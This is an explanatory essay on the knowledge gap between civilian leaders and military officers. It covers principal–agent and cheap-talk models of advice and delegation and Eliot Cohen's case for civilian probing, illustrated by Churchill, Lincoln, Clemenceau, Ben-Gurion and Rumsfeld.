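# Expertise asymmetry between civilian leaders and military professionals

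## What do military professionals know that civilian leaders do not?

In a democracy, elected leaders decide whether the armed forces fight and for what purpose, while career officers plan and conduct the fighting. The officers have usually spent decades learning this work, but the leaders who give them orders may have spent no time on it and may leave office within a few years. Expertise asymmetry is the gap between what specialists know and what their overseers know.

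Scholars treat the gap as part of an older problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "civil–military problematique". A country needs armed forces that are strong enough to defeat its enemies but do only what its government has authorized. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes the principal–agent model, which Feaver borrowed from economics to study this problem. The civilian government (the principal) delegates a job to the military (the agent), which knows more about the job and about how faithfully it is doing it. In the United States, where almost nobody expects a coup, the practical worry is that a president who cannot judge a war plan as a general would may also be unable to tell whether it serves the country's ends.

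The American president is commander in chief, and the secretary of defense, a civilian, serves under the president. The secretary's post came out of the reorganization after the Second World War, which put the army, the navy and the new air force under one head, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ("the chiefs") are the senior officers who advise the president and the secretary. Field commanders, not the chiefs, command troops in the field, and they take their orders from the president through the secretary. The National Security Council brings the president together with the main advisers on foreign and defense policy. Congress is outside this chain of command but controls the size, equipment and organization of the forces.

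### Four advantages an officer may have

Technical skill is knowledge of how equipment and units work, such as how much fuel an armored brigade burns in a day or how long it takes to unload one at a port. Much of this is in manuals, and a diligent civilian could learn a fair amount of it. In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, the political scientist Risa Brooks explains that few do because civilians have no equivalent of the schooling that officers return to at set points in their careers. Even a civilian who once served in the military saw only a small part of what a defense ministry handles. Officers have a near monopoly on technical knowledge of special operations and cyber warfare, where secrecy excludes most outsiders.

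Operational judgment is the ability to foresee what will happen when particular forces meet a particular enemy in a particular place. An officer who has it can read a landing plan and see that the second wave will arrive before the first has cleared the beach. This judgment comes from experience, exercises and the study of past campaigns, and cannot be looked up. Two competent officers may disagree about the same plan.

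Military professionals have inside information about the current state of their forces, such as which units are short of people, which aircraft can fly and what a patrol found yesterday. A retired general keeps the skill and judgment but loses this information within months. Civilian leaders get nearly all of it from the military, in reports that go up the chain of command before reaching a minister. Subordinates have reasons to soften bad news along the way.

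Officers also control how orders are carried out, which adds to the advantage their knowledge gives them. A presidential order may be only a paragraph long, and officers turn it into movements, timetables and rules for opening fire. Blankshain quotes the historian Richard Kohn as saying that officers can tailor their advice, predict nasty consequences, leak to the press, appeal to friends in Congress, or carry out a decision in a way that defeats its intent. Kohn was not describing mutiny or anything he considered demonstrably illegal.

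Civilian leaders need a different remedy for each of these advantages. A secretary of defense who doubts a claim about ships can ask a retired admiral. But the admiral can't say how many ships are fit to sail this week unless the navy allows an inspection. Even a president who understands a plan perfectly may not learn for weeks that a headquarters has quietly changed it.

### What civilians know better

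Officers also lack some of the knowledge that elected leaders have. Brooks describes elected leaders' distinctive expertise as political: they follow domestic concerns well beyond defense and have to fit military policy with everything else the state does. An officer may be an excellent judge of how to take a city but have no special insight into whether it is worth taking. That depends on the purpose of the war, which the government decides, on how many deaths and how much spending the country will accept, and on what else it could do with the same troops, funds and diplomatic credit.

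Political knowledge can change even a forecast that looks purely military. Tier (2021), in a dissertation on American civil–military relations, discusses Bosnia, where the US military opposed intervention in 1992 and prevailed. The Clinton administration later intervened and succeeded. Tier suggests that civilian leaders may have better understood how much public support they could raise, and that they could add nonmilitary resources that officers did not control. If so, the officers' estimate lacked political information that better knowledge of the Bosnian terrain would not have supplied.

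Civilians can also overrate what they know. Brooks cites Anit Mukherjee's study of India, where bureaucrats firmly control military administration and some dismiss officers' advice as parochial. Mukherjee found that dismissing this advice had damaged procurement, operations and defense planning.

In democratic theory, civilian leaders have authority because they are elected or appointed, and they keep it even when military professionals know more. Feaver calls this a "right to be wrong". The gap in knowledge affects how well civilians use that right.

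### The amateur and the official

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of this predicament early in the twentieth century, writing about officials in general. In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968), he argued that a political master is always a dilettante compared with the trained official, whether that master is a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary king or the people voting in a referendum.

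Weber thought the absolute monarch was in one sense the weakest kind of ruler. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur. A constitutional king has less formal power but often more influence over the administration, because he can check what his officials tell him against public criticism. On this account, a ruler's weakness depends less on personal ignorance than on having a single source of information, as the absolute monarch does when he hears only from his officials.

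Weber also argued that officials increase their advantage in knowledge by keeping secrets. He accepted that diplomacy and military administration need some secrecy, but he thought bureaucracies extend the "office secret" far beyond that need and resist parliamentary investigations because a poorly informed parliament is weak. Rulers once tried to limit this advantage with standing councils, in which several experts argued their positions before the ruler, who used them to check one another. The councils were slow, and rulers abandoned them when they came to value quick, unified decisions more than thorough preparation.

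Weber also qualified the argument by noting that being indispensable does not by itself confer power, or slaves would have ruled the economies that depended on them. He thought that private businesses know even more than bureaucrats about their own fields. Firms have stronger reasons to get their facts right, because a miscalculation can ruin a firm, while a wrong official statistic does the official no direct harm. A firm's secrets are also safer in its own books than they would be in public files. Weber thought that, for both reasons, government attempts to steer the economy often fail.

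Frederick's officials also had the job of carrying out the decrees. Douglas Bland, a Canadian scholar of defense management, puts this double role of expert and executor at the center of what he calls the "expert problem". Samuel Huntington, whose *The Soldier and the State* (1957) founded the modern study of the subject, had already described the relation between military expert and civilian minister as its central difficulty. Huntington gave officers three duties: to represent the needs of military security within the government, to advise on the military implications of each course of action, and to carry out the government's decision even when it goes strongly against their own judgment. Bland argues that a monopoly on expertise would be troublesome enough, but that officers must also execute policy, which requires interpreting it.

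If a minister orders the army to "keep up the pressure" on an insurgency, a general has to decide whether that means more patrols or more air strikes, and this choice may shape the war more than the minister's order does. Officers' double role as advisers and implementers also affects the advice they give before a decision. An officer's judgment of whether a mission is feasible may determine whether that officer has to lead it, which gives the officer a personal stake that a consulting engineer who will never build the bridge does not have.

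### How much experience do generals have?

Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, disputes part of the officer's lead over the civilian, which so far looks large on every count except politics. In a review of Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002), van Tol (2003), a US Navy captain, reports that Cohen compares the military with law and medicine. A senior surgeon has performed the operation many times and a senior lawyer has tried many cases, but a general at the top of the profession has rarely directed a war at that level before having to do it. The general is therefore in a sense no less a novice than the civilian "in making the great decisions of war".

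The argument is a good one, but it applies only to operational judgment at the highest level, not to technical skill or inside information. Even at that level, a general who has commanded a battalion in combat and spent years on staff plans is a different kind of novice from a former senator. The general lacks feedback. Surgeons learn within days or weeks whether an operation worked, but an army may go decades without testing its ideas about a major war, and the next enemy may not resemble the last.

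David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, was one of Cohen's four model war leaders. In a passage that van Tol quotes, he called experts' advice vital but said that experts do not make the decisions, because deciding takes an open mind and common sense, which any normal person has to some degree. From such cases Cohen drew the idea of an "unequal dialogue", a blunt and continuous debate in which the civilian keeps the final say.

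### Were officers more eager to fight?

Knowing more about war might also change how willing a person is to start one. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the political scientist Richard Betts tested the common view that generals press for war while civilians hold them back. He compared the advice of the military chiefs with the views of civilian leaders in twenty decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, including decisions on Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam.

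Before a war, the military chiefs were in general no keener to intervene than the president's civilian advisers. Zenko, in *Op-Ed Militarism*, quotes Betts's conclusion that the evidence does not support the stereotype of a "belligerent chorus of generals and admirals" intimidating peaceable civilians. Once American forces were fighting, officers tended to want force used quickly and on a large scale, while civilians preferred to limit it. In Korea, the government forbade air attacks on bases in Manchuria and let pilots bomb only the southern half of the bridges over the Yalu River. General Douglas MacArthur, the field commander, called such limits a handicap without precedent in military history. Civilians imposed them to keep the war from spreading, and MacArthur's military expertise gave him no special authority to judge that political risk.

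Later cases look similar. *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989), by David Petraeus, then an army officer and later the commander in Iraq, covers the occasions since 1973 when presidents considered using force. Petraeus found that senior officers were neither the most bellicose nor the most influential advisers on whether to fight, but that they had considerable influence on how to fight.

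*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) gives a reason to doubt that this caution comes from military expertise. Sechser compared states across the world and found that those under military rule were significantly more likely to start armed conflicts than those under civilian control. One explanation that Sechser considers is that officers are careful where civilians can punish them for a failed military action. The study compares kinds of government, and a general who runs a country has become a politician, so it cannot show what American chiefs would advise if nobody supervised them. Still, the finding makes it risky to attribute their restraint to combat experience alone.

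Advice also reflects the adviser's temperament. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) assembled records of 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that advisers' prior leanings toward or against force shape what the state does, through the counsel they give. A president may therefore have trouble telling how much of a confident recommendation comes from knowledge and how much from disposition.

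It is harder to establish whether the officers' view was better. Tier tested this using 44 decisions on the use of force, from the Berlin airlift of 1948 to the campaign against the Islamic State, some of them drawn from Betts's list. Tier expected better outcomes when officers prevailed over civilians, but three of the four disputes that officers won turned out well, compared with 19 of the 22 that civilians won. In seven cases officers went beyond arguing and resisted civilian policy, each time to keep the country out of a fight. All seven ended well, which Tier takes as a sign of sound military judgment. But 36 of the 44 decisions count as successes, so seven picked at random would all be successes more than a fifth of the time.

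The scoring is also debatable. A decision to stay out counts as a success if the United States never fought there later, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq also counts as a success. Of the four disputes the officers won, only Bosnia in 1992 is scored as a failure, and only because a later president intervened and succeeded. Tier points out that a different winner in the 1992 election might have reversed that score. The officers argued against force in all four disputes, so the list includes no case in which they persuaded reluctant civilians to go to war. It also omits disagreements over how to fight, where officers have the strongest claim to know better.

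## When should a leader defer to an adviser who knows more?

A leader who accepts that officers know more about fighting still has to decide how far to rely on them. One option is to defer, which means adopting an adviser's judgment in place of one's own. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly with firms in mind. In their models, the adviser knows all the facts but has slightly different goals from the leader.

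### Why expert advice is vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed adviser who sends a message to an uninformed leader, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because the adviser can send any message without direct penalty and the leader cannot check it. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, an adviser whose aims differ from the leader's divides the possible answers into ranges and reports, in effect, only which range contains the truth. Advice becomes more informative as their aims converge. A 2021 corrigendum by Kono and Kandori fixed incorrect steps in the proof without changing the theorem.

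Suppose a president has to decide what share of the army to send to a war, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The right share depends on the enemy's strength, which the general knows and the president does not. As far as the president can tell, every share is equally likely to be right. The general always wants 0.1 more than the president would want with the same knowledge, perhaps because the general worries more about defeat and less about the burden at home. Both know about this difference. The loss is the square of the error, so missing by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, four times the loss from missing by 0.1.

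If the president believed exact figures, the general would add 0.1 to each of them. A president who expected this would subtract 0.1, the general would then add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. The president cannot even trust the general to say whether the right share is above or below 0.5. The president would respond to "below" with 0.25 and to "above" with 0.75, the middle of each range. A general who knew that the right share was 0.45 would want 0.55. Because that is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, the general would falsely say "above".

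The dividing line has to move down to 0.3, where a general who knows that the right share is exactly 0.3 has no reason to prefer either message. The president responds to "below 0.3" with 0.15 and to "above 0.3" with 0.65, and this general wants 0.4, which is midway between those responses. With aims this far apart, the general cannot credibly divide the range into more than two parts.

Without advice, the president's best choice is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.083. The general's report reduces the expected loss to 0.031. Most of the remaining loss comes after the message "above 0.3", which leaves a wide range and an expected loss of 0.041. After "below 0.3", the expected loss is only 0.008. The president therefore learns more when the general, who is known to favor large forces, says a small one is enough.

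This is one possible reason for vague military estimates, such as those the chiefs gave before the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. An adviser may also be vague because the facts are uncertain.

If the president cannot check anything the general says, more discussion helps little. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, studied the same model with several rounds of talk. They found that when the difference in aims is below one-eighth, two rounds can do as well as the best neutral mediator. In the president's case, that lowers the expected loss only from 0.031 to 0.030.

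### When handing over the decision works better

If the president lets the general decide, the general always chooses 0.1 too much, and the loss is 0.010, about a third of the loss with advice. The loss is smaller because vague advice sometimes leaves the president wrong by as much as 0.35, and squaring the errors gives large ones disproportionate weight. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a leader does better by delegating the decision than by asking for advice, as long as the leader's and adviser's aims don't differ too much relative to the leader's uncertainty.

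Deference also does better when the leader's and the general's aims are closer. When their aims differ by 0.05, the general can credibly distinguish three ranges instead of two, and the loss with advice falls to 0.016. The loss with deference is 0.0025, about a sixth as much.

The result depends on the president leaving the general's choice alone. If the general picks 0.6, the president can work out that the right figure is 0.5 and will be tempted to correct it. A general who expects the correction will choose a higher number, so the problem of inflated figures returns. Dessein found that keeping even a veto usually makes the leader worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. This is awkward for civilian control, because a president who delegates a decision remains commander in chief and can still overrule the general. To get the full benefit of deference, a president would need a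 reputation for letting delegated decisions stand.

The president can also set limits in advance. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the best binding rule in this model lets the adviser choose freely up to a ceiling. Here the ceiling is 0.9, and it lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.0087. Washington's limits on bombing during the Korean War were loosely similar, since commanders could still decide everything the limits did not cover.

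Ceilings matter more when aims are far apart. Once the difference reaches 0.25, no single report from the general is credible, but deference is still better than an uninformed decision until the difference reaches about 0.29. At a difference of 0.3, a president who defers without a ceiling loses 0.090, slightly more than the 0.083 lost by choosing 0.5. A ceiling of 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.054.

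Dessein also identified cases in which the leader does best to give the decision to an intermediary. For example, suppose a defense secretary's preferred share is always halfway between the president's and the general's. When the president and the general differ by 0.3, the secretary and the general differ by only 0.15, so the general can credibly tell the secretary whether the answer is above or below 0.2. If the secretary then decides, the president's expected loss is 0.066, which is better than deferring to the general or choosing without advice, but not as good as the ceiling.

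### How much does the leader need to find out?

So far the president has had no independent information. Probing means questioning experts closely about their assumptions, evidence and plans without taking over their work. Eliot Cohen's case for an unequal dialogue depends on probing. In the example, successful probing narrows the range where the right answer could be.

Suppose the president learns from an inquiry which half of the range holds the answer. Choosing the middle of that half gives an expected loss of 0.021, about twice the loss from deferring to a general who wants 0.1 more than the president does. If the president learns which third holds the answer, choosing the middle of that third gives an expected loss of 0.009, slightly less than the loss from deferring.

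| How the president decides | Expected loss if aims differ by 0.1 | Expected loss if aims differ by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| After one report from the general | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| By deferring fully | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| By deferring under the best ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Alone, knowing which half holds the answer | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Alone, knowing which third holds the answer | 0.009 | 0.009 |

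Overruling the general and deferring fully work equally well when the range of answers the president still thinks possible is about three and a half times as wide as the difference in their aims. If the president has narrowed the range further than that, overruling is better than deferring fully. So a leader doesn't need to know as much as the expert to do better by overruling. In the example, the general knows the exact answer, and the president needs to know only roughly which third of the original range it is in. But a shallow inquiry may not justify overruling an expert, especially one whose aims are close to the leader's.

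Even a shallow inquiry can help the president set better limits. If the president learns that the right share is below 0.5, the best rule is to let the general choose anything up to 0.4; if it is above 0.5, the limit is 0.9. The expected loss is 0.007, which is lower than under full deference or if the president acted alone, knowing only which third of the range contains the right share.

Asking for advice after the inquiry helps less. If the leader and the general both know which half holds the answer, the general can still credibly report which of two very unequal parts of that half contains it. The expected loss is then 0.015, still worse than deferring. If both know which third holds the answer, the general's bias is too large relative to the remaining uncertainty for any single report to be credible.

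An inquiry can also make the adviser less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives an example in which the right answer is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the expert wants one-third more than the leader does. If the leader has no other source, the expert can credibly reveal whether the answer is 0, and the leader's expected loss is 0.042. Then the leader obtains private evidence that points to the right answer seven times in ten. The expert knows that this evidence will pull the decision back toward the truth, so exaggerating becomes less risky, and the expert's reports lose all credibility. The leader's loss rises to 0.071. (Full deference would cost 0.111 here, so Dessein's ranking does not hold when there are only a few widely spaced answers.)

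This objection to probing is real but limited. Lai (2014), in *Expert advice for amateurs*, studied a leader who knows only whether the answer is high or low relative to a private threshold. The expert's advice became more biased, and some leaders ended up worse off. In Lai's examples, though, leaders gained on average from having access to the information when the expert's bias was moderate. Moreno de Barreda also points to earlier work by Olszewski in which the expert wants to appear honest and the leader uses private information to cross-check the expert's statements. In that setting, knowing more helps the leader keep the expert honest. Officers who expect to go on advising the same leader probably also care somewhat about appearing honest.

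### What the simple model leaves out

The example assumes that the general is never wrong about the facts. If the general's estimate is instead typically off by 0.1 in either direction, the expected loss from full deference doubles to about 0.020, almost as much as if the president acted knowing only which half was correct. Probing becomes more valuable if it draws on evidence that is not subject to the same errors. Cohen points out that generals are themselves novices at directing a major war, which weakens the case for deference even when a general's aims match the president's exactly.

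The president also knows exactly how far the general's aims differ. In practice, a leader may not know whether a request for more troops reflects the enemy's strength or the general's caution. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested a case of this kind with 466 participants in Amsterdam. "Managers" chose among three projects, and only the "workers" knew which was best. Both wanted the same project in three of four possible situations, but their interests were opposed in the fourth. The manager could decide after hearing the worker's message, or delegate the choice and exclude some projects.

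Managers often kept the decision for themselves. When the experimenters required them to delegate, 66% let workers choose any of the three projects if interests agreed three-quarters of the time, but only 14% did so if interests agreed three-fifths of the time. Workers who had no say in the decision almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict, so asking for advice may work better in practice than the president's example suggests. However, the participants were choosing among three projects for small payments, so the results may not apply to advice about a war.

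Consulting more advisers does not necessarily help. Moreno de Barreda cites a result by Krishna and Morgan that a leader who consults two experts with similar biases, one after the other, gains nothing from hearing the more biased one. Advisers with opposed biases can be more useful. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can make the junior official more willing to reveal information, and for some differences in aims the minister then does better by listening than by delegating.

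Repeated dealings can also make advice more truthful. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), an adviser and a leader who care enough about future dealings can sustain a compromise in which the adviser reports truthfully and the leader grants at most half of the extra amount the adviser wants. The president would then send at most 0.05 too much, for a loss of no more than 0.0025. Presidents and commanders may not work together long enough to sustain such a compromise.

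A long record of advice can also be hard to interpret. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found that people take consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of limited knowledge. In their experiments, people did this even under conditions where the theory predicted they would follow the advice fully.

The general in the example also knows the answer without having to work for it. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that when subordinates have to make an effort to become informed, a leader who keeps authority or monitors closely weakens their incentive to do so. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) worked out the best limits to place on an agent who can make an effort to investigate. These limits include a ceiling and rule out choices close to the one the agent would have favored before investigating. An army that could not propose its standing plan would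 have more reason to study the alternatives. Ball and Gao also found that, for some levels of effort required to investigate, the leader is better off with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

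## Should civilian leaders question operational decisions?

In the economic models, a leader who has narrowed the range of plausible answers can overrule an expert or set better limits. In war, leaders narrow that range by asking officers about the details of their plans, but many officers think civilians should stop doing this once the fighting starts. Eliot Cohen calls their view the "normal theory" of civil–military relations. In his account in Joint Force Quarterly (2002), political leaders set objectives and some broad limits, provide resources and choose a commander. After that, they intervene only to replace a commander who fails.

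The complaint behind the theory goes back at least to the Roman historian Livy, who has a general leaving for a war in Macedonia invite anyone with advice to join the campaign or else stick to the gossip of the city. The modern version comes from Samuel Huntington, with whom Cohen did his doctorate. Huntington thought professional officers would willingly obey a civilian government that kept them out of politics and let them run their own field. He thought civilians who interfered in tactics would weaken this professionalism, and with it the officers' skill and obedience.

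In a 2021 article that the National Defense University assigns to new generals and admirals, Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn write that American military schools still teach Huntington's division of labor between civilian and military matters. Civilian leaders mostly ignore it and draw the line wherever they like on a given day, so each side tends to think the other is breaking the rules.

Many officers cite the 1991 Gulf War as proof that the normal theory works, but Cohen draws the opposite lesson from how it ended. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the field commander, went into the armistice talks with terms of reference he had drafted himself. Cohen told C-SPAN in 2002 that the State Department changed one word, replacing "negotiate" with "discuss". According to van Tol, Schwarzkopf's concessions helped Saddam Hussein survive the revolts that followed. The terms on which a war ends are a political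 matter, but the civilians had barely looked at them.

### Why Cohen rejects the division of labor

Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) starts from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as a continuation of politics. If he was right, even a small military decision may have political consequences. During the Second World War, the British had to decide whether to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots. Ships in a faster convoy would be safer, but ships that couldn't keep up would have to sail without its protection. The navy could estimate the losses either way, but it had no special competence to decide how much risk to accept when every cargo helped keep Britain in the war, and Winston Churchill, the prime minister, presided over the decision.

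Bombing raised the same problem before the Normandy landings of 1944. Air commanders disagreed about whether to attack the French railway yards, which would kill French civilians. Cohen (2014) describes how Prime Minister Churchill insisted on keeping French deaths below 10,000. Throughout May he received reports that compared the number killed with this limit and listed the "credit balance remaining".

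Officers also disagree among themselves, and then a leader who wants to defer has to choose whom to defer to. In 1943 the commanders of Britain's bombers wanted to drop strips of foil, code-named Window, to jam German radar and save their crews. The officers who defended Britain against air attack objected that the Germans would copy it and that Britain had no way to counter it. Both groups were right about their own part of the war, and Churchill had to decide between them.

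Cohen's last reason for questioning officers is that in war nobody may know the right answer, because armies fight with untried plans and under officers promoted in peacetime. He writes that between 1967 and 1973 Israel's political leaders accepted their officers' reckless assumptions about what the Arab states could do, and disaster followed. Experience can also mislead, because it is specific to one kind of fighting. Connelly (2010), in *The Unequal Professional Dialogue*, gives the example of the American general Matthew Ridgway in Korea. Ridgway had led airborne infantry in the Second World War and was better prepared for the desperate battles of 1951 than his predecessor, Walton Walker, who had led armored forces. A leader who questions an officer closely learns something about the plan and about whether the officer suits the war.

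### What the four leaders asked

Cohen based his argument on four heads of government: Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War, Georges Clemenceau in the First World War, Churchill in the Second World War, and David Ben-Gurion in Israel's war of 1948.

Churchill's inquiry into an exercise called VICTOR is the best documented example of such questioning. In January 1941, when Britain expected a German invasion, General Alan Brooke ran an exercise which assumed that the Germans had landed five divisions on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition and had them all in action within 48 hours. Two months later Churchill asked to see the details of "this remarkable feat". He asked how many ships had carried the divisions, how many vehicles and tons of stores they had brought, what losses they had suffered and how many fighters had covered the beaches. He also asked the same officers to plan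 a British landing of the same size on the French coast, under equally bad conditions. If they thought that impossible, they would have to explain why the Germans could do it.

Brooke replied eight days later that he had assumed the Germans would lose 10 percent of the force in the crossing and another 5 to 10 percent in landing, and would live partly on captured food and petrol. Churchill objected that the exercise credited the Germans with 1,500 fighter sorties over its last two days and the British with 432, although the German aircraft had farther to fly. He also asked why the Germans should capture so much petrol, but never got an answer. The exchange went on until mid-May.

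These questions mattered because the chiefs of staff were debating whether to send tanks to the Middle East. Several wanted to keep the tanks at home in case of invasion, and VICTOR made an invasion look easy. Churchill got his convoy, which lost one ship and delivered about 250 tanks. No invasion came, although that alone doesn't prove he had judged the risk correctly. Brooke, who had argued back throughout, later became head of the army and chairman of the chiefs of staff. Cohen observes that Churchill's advisers usually revised their views when they had no plausible answer to his questions, and that Churchill revised his when they had one.

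Lincoln kept replacing generals until he found Ulysses S. Grant, and he went on supervising Grant too. In August 1864, Grant wanted his troops to pursue a Confederate army near Washington to the death. Lincoln agreed, but warned that nobody would attempt it unless Grant watched it "every day and hour" and forced it. A review in the Claremont Review of Books singles out this warning. Unlike Weber's absolute monarch, who heard only from his officials, Lincoln also had his own source of information. According to a 2003 FindLaw column by John Dean, a former White House counsel, Assistant Secretary of War Charles Dana quietly observed the conduct of the war on Lincoln's behalf.

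Clemenceau became premier of France in November 1917 and spent about one day a week at the front. His two senior generals, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain, disagreed over how to conduct the defense, how closely to integrate the Allied armies, and whether to make the main effort in Flanders or Lorraine. O'Neill's *Where the Buck Stops* notes that when Clemenceau could not get them to agree, he decided himself. He settled each dispute separately and never adopted one general's whole approach. His visits to the front let him judge officers down to the level of division commanders without relying on either general's opinion of them.

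Ben-Gurion did most of his questioning before the war. In 1947 he took charge of defense at the Jewish Agency, the forerunner of Israel's government, and spent two months in meetings and interviews later called "the Seminar". According to the history magazine Segula, he asked about the equipment, commanders and strategy of the Haganah, the underground Jewish army, and about the strength of the Arab forces. He concluded that the Haganah could not withstand regular armies. *Basic assumption on the eve of the War of Independence*, from Israel's Ministry of Defense, records that he ordered the Haganah to speed up its arms purchases and asked a former British army colonel to plan a regular army. Regular Arab armies invaded in May 1948.

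Tikvah's *Ben-Gurion's Fight Over Israel's Military Was Not Just About Its Preparedness* (2020) gives a less flattering account of that episode. It argues that the militia had prepared well, and points out that its commanders generally came from parties that competed with Ben-Gurion's. He removed most of them. A leader can also use a review of an army's readiness to purge rivals, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when that is happening.

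Cohen stresses that the four men rarely gave direct orders or overruled their generals. He thinks a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always foolish, but he accepts Churchill's maxim that "it is always right to probe". The four were much more willing to replace commanders. Lincoln dismissed Irvin McDowell, George McClellan (twice), Ambrose Burnside after a couple of months and Joseph Hooker after about five. The normal theory also allows a leader to replace a commander who fails, but a leader who asks no questions in the meantime may learn of the failure only when the army loses a battle.

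### Do four successes prove anything?

Cohen told C-SPAN that he had always admired these four statesmen and wanted one each from the United States, France, Britain and Israel. That is a reasonable way to choose subjects for portraits, but it is a poor way to test a theory because it leaves out leaders who questioned their generals and lost, as well as those who left their generals alone and won.

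*The Pentagon's House Philosopher* (2002), a hostile review in The Globalist, offers Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt as possible examples of the second group. Both picked excellent commanders for the world wars and, according to the review, gave them a free hand. Wilson is a fair example, but Roosevelt is a weaker one because he ordered the 1942 landings in North Africa against the advice of George Marshall, his army chief.

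The review also lists some of Churchill's failures. He sent two of the navy's most powerful ships to the Far East without air cover, and the Japanese sank them. In early 1941 he moved troops from Libya to Greece, against the pleas of commanders on the spot, according to the review. Britain suffered more than 50,000 casualties in Greece and Crete and lost its chance to take Tripoli, which let Erwin Rommel's German forces land there. According to an essay on Uri Avnery's website, Ben-Gurion ordered a brigade into a disastrous battle at Latrun in 1948 against the advice of his General Staff.

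Cohen's defenders can answer that in such cases the leaders had stopped asking and started dictating, which is what he warns against. This may be true, but if critics and admirers decide only after the battle whether a leader was probing or dictating, every victory will count for the theory and no defeat will count against it. Cohen also offers cases in which leaders asked too little and did badly, namely Vietnam, the end of the Gulf War and Israel before 1973, but he chose those cases too. His evidence is good enough to show that a civilian's questions can expose weak assumptions, as in VICTOR, but it is much weaker evidence that leaders who ask more questions win more wars.

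The Claremont reviewer shares Cohen's admiration for Lincoln and Churchill but argues that whether a decision is correct matters more than whether a civilian or an officer makes it. On this view, Lincoln was right to drive his generals because he correctly understood that victory meant destroying the Confederate armies. Clemenceau managed Foch and Pétain well but then overrode Foch's demand to occupy the western Rhineland. Foch called the resulting peace an armistice for twenty years, and the reviewer thinks he was right.

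But leaders cannot simply follow the rule "make the correct decision." When two confident generals disagree, a leader doesn't yet know which of them is correct and needs a way to find out. The argument for questioning them is that it improves the odds of choosing correctly. The reviewer is right, though, that questions about means cannot correct a wrong aim. Churchill could have asked equally searching questions about shipping and fighter sorties in a war that Britain should not have fought.

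### When questions become a burden

Critics of Cohen's advice most often complain that it licenses micromanagement. Senior officers have less energy for new decisions if they spend their nights defending old ones. Brooke's diaries show how frustrating it was to work under Churchill, who he wrote in September 1944 had "only got half the picture in his mind" and talked absurdities. Brooke thought England would certainly have been lost without Churchill, but that under him it had been "on the verge of disaster time and again".

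Cohen replies that the meddling should be selective. The VICTOR inquiry took Brooke's staff some days and dealt with a single exercise that bore on an urgent choice. Cohen blames the failure in Vietnam partly on civilians who chose bombing targets but never questioned the ground strategy. By this standard, the number of questions matters less than their subject. But a leader has to guess in advance which details will turn out to be important, and the advice to be selective provides no method for doing so.

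Few politicians may be able to do what Churchill did. He had fought in wars and written about them, and he read decoded German messages. Dean drew up a daunting list of skills that Cohen's leaders shared, including an appetite for detail and the ability to combine masses of changing information. He doubted that George W. Bush had any of these skills or could learn them quickly, and concluded that Bush should leave the war to the military.

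Cohen argued on PBS NewsHour that an average politician could ask the army the same questions Lincoln did. Lincoln, he said, had served for about a month in an Indian campaign and never seen combat, but he was good at asking what the army was trying to do and how it would do it. This seems only half right. The arithmetic in Churchill's questions was simple, but he had to know that landings depend on shipping, stores and air cover before he could ask about them. Lincoln and Ben-Gurion studied hard to learn such things. A busy president could probably learn enough about one or two critical decisions, but not about everything an army does.

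### Did Rumsfeld follow Cohen's advice?

The argument began to matter in practice in the summer of 2002, when Bush told a reporter that he was reading *Supreme Command*. The country was debating whether to invade Iraq when Cohen appeared on CNN's *Interview With Author of 'Supreme Command'* (2002) that August. Cohen favored an invasion and sat on a board that advised Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, but he insisted that the book was not about Iraq. The Globalist, citing unnamed Pentagon sources, reported that Rumsfeld and his deputies were already using the book's arguments to discredit officers who opposed their plans.

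Bush does not seem to have behaved like Cohen's four leaders. In March 2003, as the invasion began, his press secretary said the president believed in letting "the experts run the war". Cohen told Dean that Bush was at least more active than his father had been in 1991.

Rumsfeld questioned operational decisions. During the Afghan campaign he reportedly spoke to General Tommy Franks, the regional commander, three or four times a day. For Iraq, military planners wanted something like a repeat of 1991, with a long air campaign and a large army. Rumsfeld pushed Franks toward a faster attack with a ground force about two-fifths the size of the 1991 force. A later essay in the Claremont Review of Books sets out his political reasons for changing the operational plan. Bush had not formally committed himself to war, and a huge buildup would have been hard to reverse. Kuwait was the only country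 from which the army could attack. A smaller force might also surprise the Iraqis before they could wreck their oil fields.

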